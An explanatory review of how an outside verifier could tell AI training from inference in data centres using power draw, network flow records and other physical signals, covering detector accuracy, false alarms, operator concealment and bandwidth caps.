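# Telling AI training from inference by power draw, network traffic and heat

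## What training and inference do to a chip, and who wants to tell them apart

Large AI models run on clusters of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which can be used for both training and inference. Training runs a model on data and updates its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions, without changing the weights. An outsider cannot tell which is happening by looking at the building, but the chips' electricity use, data traffic, heat and electromagnetic radiation all change with the work. In recent years a small group of engineers and policy researchers has been asking how much an outside party, the verifier, can learn from such signals about a cluster whose owner, the operator, may have reasons to mislead.

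### The rules that need a check

Interest in telling training from inference comes from regulation that singles out large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and it puts extra duties on the developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers to count their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms for enforcing such rules, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent way to check the count.

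Treaty proposals go further than reporting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how two rival states that agree not to train models above a certain size could each verify that the other was complying. Switching the chips off would prove compliance, but it would also end the economic value and critical services that existing models provide. A workable agreement therefore needs a test that detects training while allowing inference. Scher and Thiergart chose the size of a training run because it is a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model might be, but they conceded that it is unlikely to remain a sufficient one, since danger can come from later refinement of a model or from running it.

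### One training iteration

A training run repeats one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. Each iteration starts with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of training text layer by layer and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all the work is multiplying large matrices, so the speed of the chip's arithmetic units limits how fast the pass runs, and power draw is high. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which shows in which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and how much a small change would reduce it. This takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and keeps power draw high.

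Large runs spread the batch over many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Before updating the weights, the groups have to average their gradients, which means sending roughly one number per weight across the cluster. During this exchange, the arithmetic units wait for data from the network, and power falls. Scher and Thiergart note that developers sometimes overlap the exchange with computation. This should make the dip in power shallower.

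The iteration ends with the optimiser update. Each chip reads the old weights, the averaged gradients and some running statistics from memory and writes new weights back. This takes little arithmetic for each number moved, so memory speed is the limit and the arithmetic units are mostly idle again. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded the supply current of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and found that the update appeared as a brief, deep dip in power. The update did more than any other phase to make training recognisable. Inference has no backward pass, gradient exchange or update.

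From further away, the stages of an iteration look like two. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes them as a high-power computing phase followed by a low-power communication phase. Its simulation takes most of its training figures from Ko and Zhu, who modelled AI training to study the stability of electricity grids. In that model, the cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power in the low phase drops by about 30% of the peak. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, has a slower cycle and a much larger drop, about 80% of the peak.

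This rhythm is visible at the scale of a building because the chips are synchronized. No group can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished the current one, so thousands of small dips coincide and add up to a large one. The same dependence makes the rhythm, or iteration cadence, unsteady, because one overheating GPU or congested link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that such faults can cut throughput by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours.

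The training cycle also doesn't always repeat about once a second. Its length depends on the model, the batch size and the layout of the cluster. In a worked example based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart put one iteration at 6.2 seconds, about three times the longest training cycle in Ko and Zhu's range. A detector tuned to the usual range could miss such a run even if the run's operator wasn't trying to hide it.

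### One inference request

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt, processing all its tokens in parallel as in the forward pass of training, so arithmetic speed is again the limit and power is high. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each token, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again but does fairly little arithmetic with them, so memory speed is the limit and power is lower than in prefill.

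A service with many users handles requests together through continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and new ones join at every decode step. The load on the chip therefore changes from step to step, with a loose rhythm but no single frequency. Kimpson and colleagues model it as noise spread between 0.1 and 4 cycles a second. They add prefill as short pulses arriving at random, about one every 12 seconds. They also add a slower swing for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some parts of the network and the work per step varies with what users ask. The form of the model follows from how serving software schedules its work, but the researchers chose the sizes of the fluctuations themselves and deliberately made them large to make detection harder.

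The difference in power draw between training and inference grows with scale. Copies of a model that serve different users don't need to wait for each other, so the fluctuations in their power draw partly cancel. With M independent copies, average power grows in proportion to M, but the fluctuations grow only as the square root of M. Relative to their average, a hundred copies together fluctuate a tenth as much as one copy does. In a synchronous training run, the chips' power draw rises and falls together, so the fluctuations don't cancel.

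Average power distinguishes training from inference much less reliably than the rhythm of the power draw does. An inference service that reads long documents and writes short answers spends most of its time in prefill and can use its chips heavily, while an inefficient training run may leave its chips idle at times. In the simulation, inference put more fluctuating power than training into the frequencies of interest, but training stood out because its fluctuations were concentrated at one frequency.

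### Where a signal can be read

A verifier has a choice of measuring points, and the choice settles much of what it can hope to see.

| Measuring point | How fast it samples | Chips in one reading | Can the operator forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | Tens of updates a second | One | Yes, the operator's software reports the values |
| Probe on the supply cable | Up to about 10 million samples a second | One | Not the reading, if the probe is sealed |
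| Rack or facility meter | Around 10 samples a second | A rack, or the whole site | Not the reading, but other loads and batteries can change what reaches it |
| Network tap | Continuously, as data passes | From one chip to a cluster, depending on the link | Not the record, but encryption can hide the contents |
| Sensors in the surroundings | Very fast for an antenna, slow for heat | From one server to the whole site | Not the reading, though shielding or other equipment can interfere |

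The chip's own counters provide the most detail, since they report temperature, clock speed and data traffic as well as power. These readings, called telemetry, pass through software the operator controls. The operator could therefore report values without measuring anything, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, or replay a recording of permitted work while something else runs. Secure hardware and attested firmware could in principle prevent this, but according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), nothing of the kind exists yet.

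A probe clamped around the supply cable measures only one quantity, the magnetic field of the current, but the verifier owns the device and so gets the reading independently. The probe's very high sampling rate is more than the job needs. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal below 20,000 cycles a second, and reducing the sampling rate of their recordings 256-fold made little difference to their classifier.

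Each probe of this kind measures only one chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that narrow margins of error might require a sensor for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. They suggest one per rack if the verifier can accept wider margins. A meter at the rack or the facility's input is also far easier to add to an existing building. But it samples about a million times more slowly than the probe, power supplies smooth out fast changes before they reach it, and it measures the combined power draw of everything the site is running.

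Network taps could in principle show the most, because they intercept the data that the chips exchange. The strongest versions would require redesigning proprietary hardware next to the chips, and taps placed further out capture only part of the traffic. Antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the racks are other possible sensors. Infrared satellite images may show that a data centre is in use, but not what it is used for.

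Forging the reading of any sensor outside the chip is different from changing the signal it measures. An operator who cannot tamper with a sealed meter can still disguise the work by rearranging it, so that the meter accurately records a misleading signal. This usually makes training less efficient, because the operator may train more slowly or need more computation to reach the same model quality.

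### Scoring a detector

A detector scores a stretch of recording, called a window, by how much it looks like training, and flags the window if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of training windows it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other.

Studies also differ in what they count. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses five-second windows and counts one as training only if it contains a complete optimiser update, so the detection rate excludes windows that catch only part of an update. Kimpson and colleagues use five-minute windows and also report rates for whole runs, which differ from rates per window because a run that lasts weeks gives the detector many chances.

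It also gives the detector many chances to be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a meter that makes a decision every five minutes wrongly flags a cluster running only permitted work about three times a day. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of permitted windows in a calibration recording crossed it. If that rate held in use, one decision every five seconds would produce more than 800 false flags per chip per day. Kimpson's monitor therefore raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look suspicious.

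Some papers instead report accuracy, the share of all recordings that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the mix of training and inference in the test. If a detector correctly labels 97% of training recordings and 97% of inference recordings, but only 1% of all recordings are training, about three quarters of those it flags as training will be inference.

The rates also depend on what kind of operator the verifier faces. A compliant operator runs only the inference it has declared, and its recordings give the false-alarm rate. An honest operator trains and does not hide it; Kimpson and colleagues call this operator "benign". A concealing operator trains, tries to avoid detection, and in their study knows the detector, its threshold and the specification of the meter. Detection rates against honest operators show whether there is a signal at all. Rates against concealing operators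 matter more for a treaty, but they apply only to the disguises that have been tested. How much a disguise slows training also matters. Scher and Thiergart judged that a state could accept training 20% more slowly if that made training look like inference.

### How the idea developed

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, relied on training records rather than physical signals. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the operator would keep a full record of how it had trained the model. A verifier could then repeat small segments of the run in a data centre that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. This can establish a great deal about a declared run, but it also exposes code and weights that companies and governments guard closely, which is one reason to look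 for a less intrusive method.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) looked at information that cloud companies already had. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it often collects data on power, network use and how busy the chips are. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to show up as tens of thousands of chips, steadily busy, exchanging data in regular patterns and communicating little with the outside world. Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clusters, because the earlier researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

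In that scheme the cloud company does the checking. Between rival states, the company may belong to the side under suspicion, so Scher and Thiergart reassessed the possible signals for that case and found few reliable. The number of chips in a job is weak evidence when one government controls all the jobs and can split a large one into pieces. Numerical precision is also unreliable, since developers also train large models in the low-precision formats once associated with inference. Power draw and chip utilisation looked informative but could be disguised at moderate cost. They found it more promising to physically limit communication between groups of chips and to compare later signals with recordings of work that an inspector had approved.

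Baker and colleagues gave sensors outside the chip a larger role, as one of six layers of verification alongside security features in the chips, network taps, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In their plan, the verifier would mainly use the sensors to check declared work against the chips' activity, looking for work that runs suspiciously slowly, chips that use more power than the work needs, and physical signals that do not fit it. They list sorting workloads into training and inference only as a supplementary method, because it is too coarse to check a rule about particular kinds of training or deployment. That objection is fair for detailed rules, but checking a plain ban on large training runs requires less precision.

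Ansari's April 2026 survey of the field found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power alone, and no systematic tests of workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Studies later that year supplied some of both. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry from nine types of GPU to identify training with about 98% accuracy, though their detection rate fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp used a cable probe to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility in which their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a separate study, Kimpson also used a cable probe and reported false alarms on 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Both sets of probe measurements come from a single H200, and the facility's power trace was simulated, so none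 of these three studies shows how well a detector would perform at a working site with thousands of chips.

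## Power measured in working clusters

Most power measurements from working sites come from engineers planning electricity supply. Nobody running these clusters was hiding anything, so the measurements show the easiest case a verifier could face.

In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) measured the combined power of whole rows of racks in Microsoft's cloud every two seconds. Training clusters peaked at 97% of the power set aside for them, leaving about 3% headroom, while inference clusters peaked at 79%, leaving about 21%. An earlier preprint of the paper, *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), put the headroom for training at about 10%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both versions found less headroom in training and gave the same explanation. Either kind of work can push the chips in a single server to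 their rated power or past it, but across many servers these peaks coincide in training and rarely do in inference.

Headroom is of limited use to a verifier because it depends on how much power the operator provisioned. The size of the power swings is more informative. Within two seconds, the power draw of the training clusters changed by up to 37.5% of the provisioned amount, compared with 9% for inference. Over 40 seconds, inference power rose by no more than 11.8%. Readings every two seconds are too slow to follow iterations that repeat once a second, but they were enough to show this difference.

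### Newer sites and servers

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger site, a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. It can run either training or inference. Meta planned the cluster's electricity supply around pretraining, the largest stage of training, because it needs the most power.

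Ordinary operations at Meta also complicate power readings. The racks' power supplies consistently overstate consumption, so Meta corrects their readings with sensors on electrical panels that each feed several racks. Cooling takes roughly a tenth of the planned power and rises in summer, so the reading for a whole site varies with the weather. Meta also found that it could get the most computing from a fixed electricity supply by installing more GPUs and limiting each to 80% of its maximum power. This limit lowers the peaks of a training iteration but has little effect on the pauses for communication, when power is already low, so the swings shrink even though the operator is not trying to conceal them.

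Measurements on smaller groups of servers give more detail. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power readings taken every 0.1 seconds at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, on servers with four H100 GPUs each. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 70B on 2 to 16 servers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 1 to 16 servers and ran inference with Llama 3 70B on one, varying the number of prompts and how fast they arrived. The readings came from the chips' own counters, which for NVIDIA GPUs are accurate to about 5%.

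Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They took readings once a minute at the rack's power distribution unit, outside the server. These readings record the power level well but are too infrequent to show single iterations. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined that data with public benchmark recordings, sampled about every two seconds, from clusters of up to 64 similar servers.

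### The shape of a trace, from milliseconds to days

Only laboratory instruments capture the fastest changes. In *AI Load Dynamics*, Li and Li (2025) connected an oscilloscope to a workstation with one consumer GPU and trained a small language model on that GPU. When training paused to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which a run can resume after a failure, the GPU's current fell from near its peak to almost idle within milliseconds. During inference on the same GPU, a new request raised the current from its baseline to 20–25 amperes in less than 200 milliseconds, and the current dropped sharply when the request finished. An abrupt change in current is therefore not enough to identify training.

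Over seconds, the power used in training rises and falls in a repeating cycle. Patel and colleagues recorded three models being fine-tuned on an eight-GPU server. One of them, RoBERTa, took about a second per iteration, with a small dip in power between the forward and backward passes and a larger one at the end, when the GPUs waited for each other. In that last dip, power fell to 75% of the chips' rating for RoBERTa, 50% for GPT-NeoX and 20%, the idle level, for Flan-T5. Cycle length also varies. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a study of how training can disturb electricity grids, cites measured swings that repeat from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The slowest are well outside the range that Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

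Some training has hardly any visible rhythm at this scale. Newkirk and colleagues found that training language models produced a square wave, with stretches of high power separated by troughs, while training image classifiers drew nearly constant power once it was running. They likened the classifiers' power trace to that of conventional scientific simulation. This exception matters less for rules on large language models than for claims to detect training in general.

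On a single server, the prefill spikes and decode plateaus of inference can also form a regular cycle. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) published power measurements from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, sampled every 0.1 seconds on several generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Some of the inference tests kept a fixed number of requests running at all times. The requests started together and reached their set length at about the same time, and then a new group replaced them, so the power pattern repeated with a period close to the time needed to answer one request. Users of a public service send requests at irregular times and get answers of different lengths, which should make this cycle less regular.

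Over minutes, the clearest signs of training are its interruptions. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, computation largely stopped while the system saved a checkpoint, and power fell to a plateau near the level of an idle GPU. The software saves at fixed intervals, so the drops came at regular times. Inference under steady load showed no such drops, because power swung between prefill and decode without returning to idle. When requests were sparse or bursty, however, the GPUs went idle between them, and the steepest changes in power became about twenty times larger than under steady load. A deep drop is therefore better evidence of training on a busy cluster than on a quiet one, and better still if it recurs at regular intervals.

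Testing a model during training also changes the power draw. In Vercellino and colleagues' Stable Diffusion runs, the software periodically paused training to generate images and check their quality. On 16 servers, total power then varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The language model's fine-tuning runs began with about three minutes of loading and setup, followed by rapid fluctuations with occasional quiet periods. These fluctuations became more pronounced as the number of servers grew, because more chips had to exchange data and wait for each other.

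Such changes add up across a large cluster, though estimates of the swing per chip differ by more than a factor of two. Newkirk and colleagues calculated that the power draw of a cluster of 80,000 chips would swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds, or 300 watts per chip. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* uses 667 watts per chip, assuming that each H100 falls from full power to idle. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a design for a rack power supply, supports the larger figure, describing an almost instant 80% drop in an H100's power when the chips pause to communicate. A meter at the site's edge may record much smaller swings than either figure implies if the operator uses equipment to smooth them.

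Startups, shutdowns and failed jobs also produce large changes in power. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports changes as fast as 193.7 megawatts per second in a trace derived from an H100 training job. A site's power can also fall suddenly for reasons unrelated to what the chips are running. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which data centres disconnected from the grid after a fault on a transmission line, including one in July 2026 that removed more than 3 gigawatts of demand in and around Northern Virginia. A verifier with only a power meter would need the grid operator's records to rule out such causes.

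Over hours, a large training run draws power steadily, like an industrial load. Mughees and colleagues describe thousands of chips running at or near rated power for days or months, with brief falls towards an idle level of 20 to 25% when the chips synchronise or save a checkpoint. Inference power varies with user demand. Patel and colleagues saw a daily cycle in the power draw of Microsoft's interactive inference clusters, and Mughees and colleagues also describe a weekly cycle.

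A daily cycle in power draw does not reliably distinguish inference from training. Vercellino and colleagues used their server measurements to simulate a year at two kinds of site. The inference site, driven by Microsoft's published request patterns, drew more power from morning until late evening and on weekdays. As average use rose, this cycle faded because the servers were busy most of the time. The other site ran many small training and fine-tuning jobs, timed according to logs from an AI laboratory in Shanghai. Its power also rose during the working day, because that was when people submitted jobs. A flat trace can therefore come from a long training run or an inference service near capacity, and a daily cycle can come from inference or many small training jobs.

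### Why average power is a poor guide

The measurements on H100 servers show how misleading average power can be. The eight-GPU figures below cover the entire server, which the manufacturer rates at 10.2 kilowatts. The four-GPU figures cover only the processors, which have a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

| Server | Work | Power per server | Source |
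|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | Idle | 1.86 kW (median) | Latif and colleagues |
| 8 GPUs | Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW (median) | Latif and colleagues |
| 8 GPUs | Training an image classifier in large batches | 6.26 kW (median) | Latif and colleagues |
| 8 GPUs | Fine-tuning Llama 70B on 64 servers | 5.91 kW (mean) | Newkirk and colleagues |
| 8 GPUs | Fine-tuning Llama 70B on 8 servers | 7.73 kW (mean) | Newkirk and colleagues |
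| 8 GPUs | Training GPT-3 175B on 64 servers | 7.67 kW (mean) | Newkirk and colleagues |
| 8 GPUs | Fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on one server | 7.92 kW (median) | Latif and colleagues |
| 4 GPUs | Idle | 0.42 kW (mean) | Vercellino and colleagues |
| 4 GPUs | Busy inference with Llama 3 70B | 2.8–2.9 kW (mean) | Vercellino and colleagues |
| 4 GPUs | Training Stable Diffusion on 16 servers | 0.75–3.0 kW (range) | Vercellino and colleagues |

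Power draw varies widely even among training jobs. Training the image classifier with small batches kept the GPUs only 36% busy and drew less than half the server's rated power for more than 26 hours. Training Llama 70B drew about 30% more power per server on 8 servers than on 64. A verifier who treated high power as the sign of training would miss the image classifier job and might rank the two Llama runs wrongly.

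Inference can reach the same power levels. At about 25 prompts a second, the four-GPU inference server was already close to its maximum of 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts. That is nearly the peak of about 3 kilowatts per server in the Stable Diffusion runs, and far above their troughs. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, the inference site peaked at 80% of its rated power and the training site at 73%, the reverse of the order in Microsoft's clusters. The results are compatible because the simulated site ran a mix of smaller jobs whose peaks did not all coincide. They show that the level of power depends as much on how an operator fills a cluster as on whether it trains models there.

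Averages also discard the features a verifier needs to tell training from inference, namely the peaks in power, how quickly it changes and the extent to which servers peak together. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which presents a method for estimating an inference site's power from measurements on a few servers, found that models based on average power miss all three.

Wang and colleagues provide two ways to measure them. The first, spectral entropy, describes how regular a trace is. It removes the average power, splits what remains into *K* frequencies and calculates the share *p*ₖ of the fluctuation at each one. The entropy is then

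H = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*.

The result is 0 if all the fluctuation is at one frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly across frequencies. Iterations that repeat at a steady rate should give a low value whatever the server's average power, though the regular cycle in Wang and colleagues' inference tests would lower it too.

Their second measure shows whether chips change power together. It divides the steepest changes in a server's total power by the sum of the steepest changes in its individual chips' power. A value near 1 means that the changes coincide, and a lower value means that they partly cancel. Within one server, this isn't enough to tell training from inference, because GPUs that share the work of a single large model during inference also rise and fall in power together. The measure would distinguish the two better across many servers running separate copies of a model.

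### Recognising supercomputer jobs

Research on identifying work from its power draw began on scientific supercomputers. To catch people who misused such machines, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether the power draw of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory revealed which program was running. With a set of scientific benchmark programs, they recognised a program in about 95% of the cases in which it ran (its recall). Köhler and colleagues (2021) also recognised computing jobs from their power signatures, and Karimi and colleagues (2024) sorted the jobs of a leading American supercomputer into classes by the shape of their power use.

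This work shows that programs leave recognisable traces in a machine's power draw, but the task was easier than a verifier's. No one had altered the programs to resemble one another, and their users had no reason to. A verifier would also have to decide whether an unfamiliar program is training a model, not just recognise a known one. It could miss a new training method that looks unlike every example in the reference collection, or mistake a new inference service for training because it resembles one of the training examples. Heim and colleagues' doubt that such accuracy would carry over to commercial clusters also applies here.

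### Whose data and whose labels

Large cloud companies rarely publish their sites' power use, which they regard as commercially sensitive. Patel and colleagues released only part of Microsoft's data and normalised the numbers, so outsiders can see the relative size of the swings but not the actual power. Of the earlier datasets that Wang and colleagues compared with their own, only MIT Supercloud included power traces over time, and it covers a mix of users' jobs without varying the settings systematically. This shortage of data is one reason simulation matters in this field, and Kimpson and colleagues modelled a site's power instead of recording it.

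The detailed public recordings also don't cover the largest clusters. The biggest in Newkirk and colleagues' collection used 512 GPUs, while commercial developers train on tens of thousands. A larger cluster has more chips to synchronise, but also more failures and more equipment doing other work, so multiplying a small trace by the number of servers may not match the meter reading at a large site.

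Differences in how researchers measured power can be mistaken for differences between workloads, even in good recordings. Wang and colleagues logged instantaneous power for fine-tuning but mostly a smoothed average for inference, which lowers peaks shorter than a second. A classifier trained on both sets could partly learn to recognise the measuring software, and would then score better on the dataset than in a real data centre.

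The verifier must also be able to trust the labels. The operator of Microsoft's clusters identified which ones trained models and which ran inference, and the researchers in the laboratory studies ran the jobs themselves. Relying on such labels is reasonable for planning electricity supply, but a verifier who needs examples from a suspected operator's own cluster would depend on that operator to label them honestly. An operator who passed off training as inference during the recordings could teach the detector to mistake training for inference. To prevent this, the verifier would have to supervise the recordings or run known jobs on the operator's hardware.

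## Network traffic inside and outside the cluster

A power meter measures a site's total power draw. Network traffic is more specific because every transfer has a sender, a receiver, a size and a time. A verifier could monitor the links between chips inside a cluster or those between the site and the outside world. Training produces heavy traffic on the internal links and needs little external traffic, while a public inference service depends on the external links.

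### What moves, and how much

Developers usually split a large training run across chips in several ways at once. Data parallelism spreads the batch over replicas of the model, which then average their gradients. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which pass intermediate results, called activations, from one chip to the next. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications between chips and needs so much communication that it normally stays inside one server.

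Averaging the gradients takes a lot of traffic. A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion gradients, which take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision. A common way to average them is a ring all-reduce, in which each of N replicas cuts its gradients into N pieces. The pieces travel around the ring once to be added up and once more to distribute the totals, so each replica sends 2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 GB in every iteration. That is 277 GB for a hundred replicas and approaches 280 GB as N grows. To save memory, many developers store only a slice of the weights on each chip. The chips must then also collect the missing slices from each other before they can compute, which raises the total to about 420 GB.

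An inference service exchanges requests and answers with its users. If each token takes 4 bytes, a service that produces a million output tokens a second sends 4 MB/s. Real services send more, because they wrap each token in formatting as they stream it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) puts this overhead at about 200 bytes per token, which would bring the total to roughly 200 MB/s. Even at that rate, the service would take about 23 minutes to send its users as much data as one replica sends in one training iteration.

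A training run inside one building keeps its gradients there, so a monitor at the site's boundary would mostly record training data coming in and an occasional checkpoint going out. Heavy boundary traffic suggests that some chips are serving users, but others may be training at the same time. Light traffic could come from a training run or from a model that the operator uses internally. An operator could also pad the boundary traffic with meaningless data at little cost.

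### Internal traffic in large inference services

Inside the cluster, training and inference traffic differ most clearly when each copy of the served model fits in one server, because the servers then exchange little data. The difference can be less clear for large mixture-of-experts models, because a service may spread the selectable parts of such a model, called experts, over many servers. At every layer with experts, a chip sends a token's activations to the chips that hold the selected experts and gets the results back.

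Inference can move as much data between chips as training does. Suppose a model represents each token by 8,000 numbers of two bytes each and sends it to eight experts in each of 60 layers. Sending the data there and back moves about 15 MB per token, so a group of chips that processes 10,000 tokens a second moves about 150 GB/s. By comparison, a training replica in the 70-billion-parameter example sends 47 GB/s when iterations take six seconds. The inference figure is an upper estimate, since some experts will be on the same chip or server and services can compress the activations. It is still large enough to make volume alone an unreliable sign of training.

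Many services also run prefill and decode on separate machines. After a prefill machine reads a prompt, it sends the decode machine a cache of intermediate results so the decode machine doesn't have to process the prompt again. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model with a fairly standard layout. With that layout and 16-bit numbers, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token, or 3.3 GB for a 10,000-token prompt. A 1,000-token answer takes up only 4 KB before formatting.

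The pattern of transfers should distinguish training from inference better than the volume of transfers. In ordinary training, all replicas exchange gradients at the same point in each iteration. In inference, expert traffic stays within the group of chips that serves one copy of the model, and caches move in one direction, whenever prompts arrive. Testing this would require traffic records from large inference clusters, and Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that little public data on such clusters existed.

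### Reconstructing training from flow records

Training traffic is better documented. In *LLMPrism* (2025), Jiang, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud reconstructed training jobs on a production platform from network records alone. They wanted to find out why customers' jobs slowed down. The platform's provider rents out the chips but cannot see how customers configure their jobs. Its network switches record each flow of data, including its start time, duration, size, source and destination. LLMPrism uses these records without reading the transmitted data.

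The method first groups chips into jobs. It puts any two chips that exchange data in the same group and merges groups that share a chip. Traffic within a server doesn't pass through the switches, so the method also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

Next, the method determines how each job divides its work. For each pair of chips, an algorithm searches for sudden changes in the gaps between flows, which mark where one iteration ends and the next begins. Flow sizes then distinguish pipeline transfers, which are all the same size within an iteration, from gradient exchanges, which break up into flows of various sizes. The method corrects errors using the fact that gradient exchange links whole groups. If chip A averages gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same group. Finally, the method reconstructs a timeline for each chip, treating the end of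 each burst of gradient traffic as the end of an iteration.

Jiang and colleagues identified 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records and confirmed them with the customers. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, their method classified every pair of communicating chips correctly, also from one minute of records. Accuracy was 96% without the correction step. In another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline differed from the software's logs by at most 0.3%.

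For a verifier, the timeline is the most useful result, because it shows that traffic can reveal the timing of training iterations even when its contents are hidden. The perfect score for identifying jobs is less useful, because the clusters were already known to be training and the method only had to separate one training job from another. Its first step would group the chips of a large inference service just as easily, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test the later steps on inference. They also had the help of the provider, which owned the switches and knew which server held each chip. The customers had no reason to disguise their traffic.

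### Tapping the network

A verifier that can't trust the operator's switches would need its own taps. A tap's record doesn't pass through the operator's software, unlike the traffic counters that chips report, which some classifiers use as inputs. Baker and colleagues consider taps that copy the contents of the traffic, including the small programs that tell each chip what to compute. The verifier would rerun a random sample of these programs on chips that both sides trust, to check whether the cluster ran only the declared code.

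The volume of data makes tapping a cluster's internal links difficult. Links between chips carry terabytes per second and links between servers about 100 GB/s, so a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. The taps would have to keep only random samples or analyse the data as it passes. Encryption is also a problem, but the operator could disclose the keys to chips under its own supervision or leave internal traffic unencrypted. Baker and colleagues write that even with readable data, proving that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

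Distinguishing training from inference may not require recording the contents of network traffic. Flow records like those in *LLMPrism* take up far less space than the contents, and encryption leaves the sizes and times of transfers visible. The contents matter more for narrower rules, such as a limit on what data a developer may train on.

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting the taps at the data centre's boundary instead. Their device would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves. The verifier would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work without showing it to the verifier. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of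 finding at least one false record. The device would also remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. It is meant to stop the operator from sending the results of a secret training run out over the network unnoticed, but it would not detect the run itself.

### Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

All of these methods require the verifier to interpret what it records. A cap on bandwidth avoids this by making training across many chips too slow to be practical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, in person or by camera, without seeing any code. The researchers expect the necessary equipment to take less than two years to develop.

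The paper illustrates the limit with Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary data-parallel training, a pod has to send and receive about 812 GB of gradients in each 6.2-second iteration, or 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference on the same model, the paper estimates that a pod reads at most 40,000 tokens a second, which at 17 bits per token is 85 KB/s. The training rate is about 1.5 million times the inference rate.

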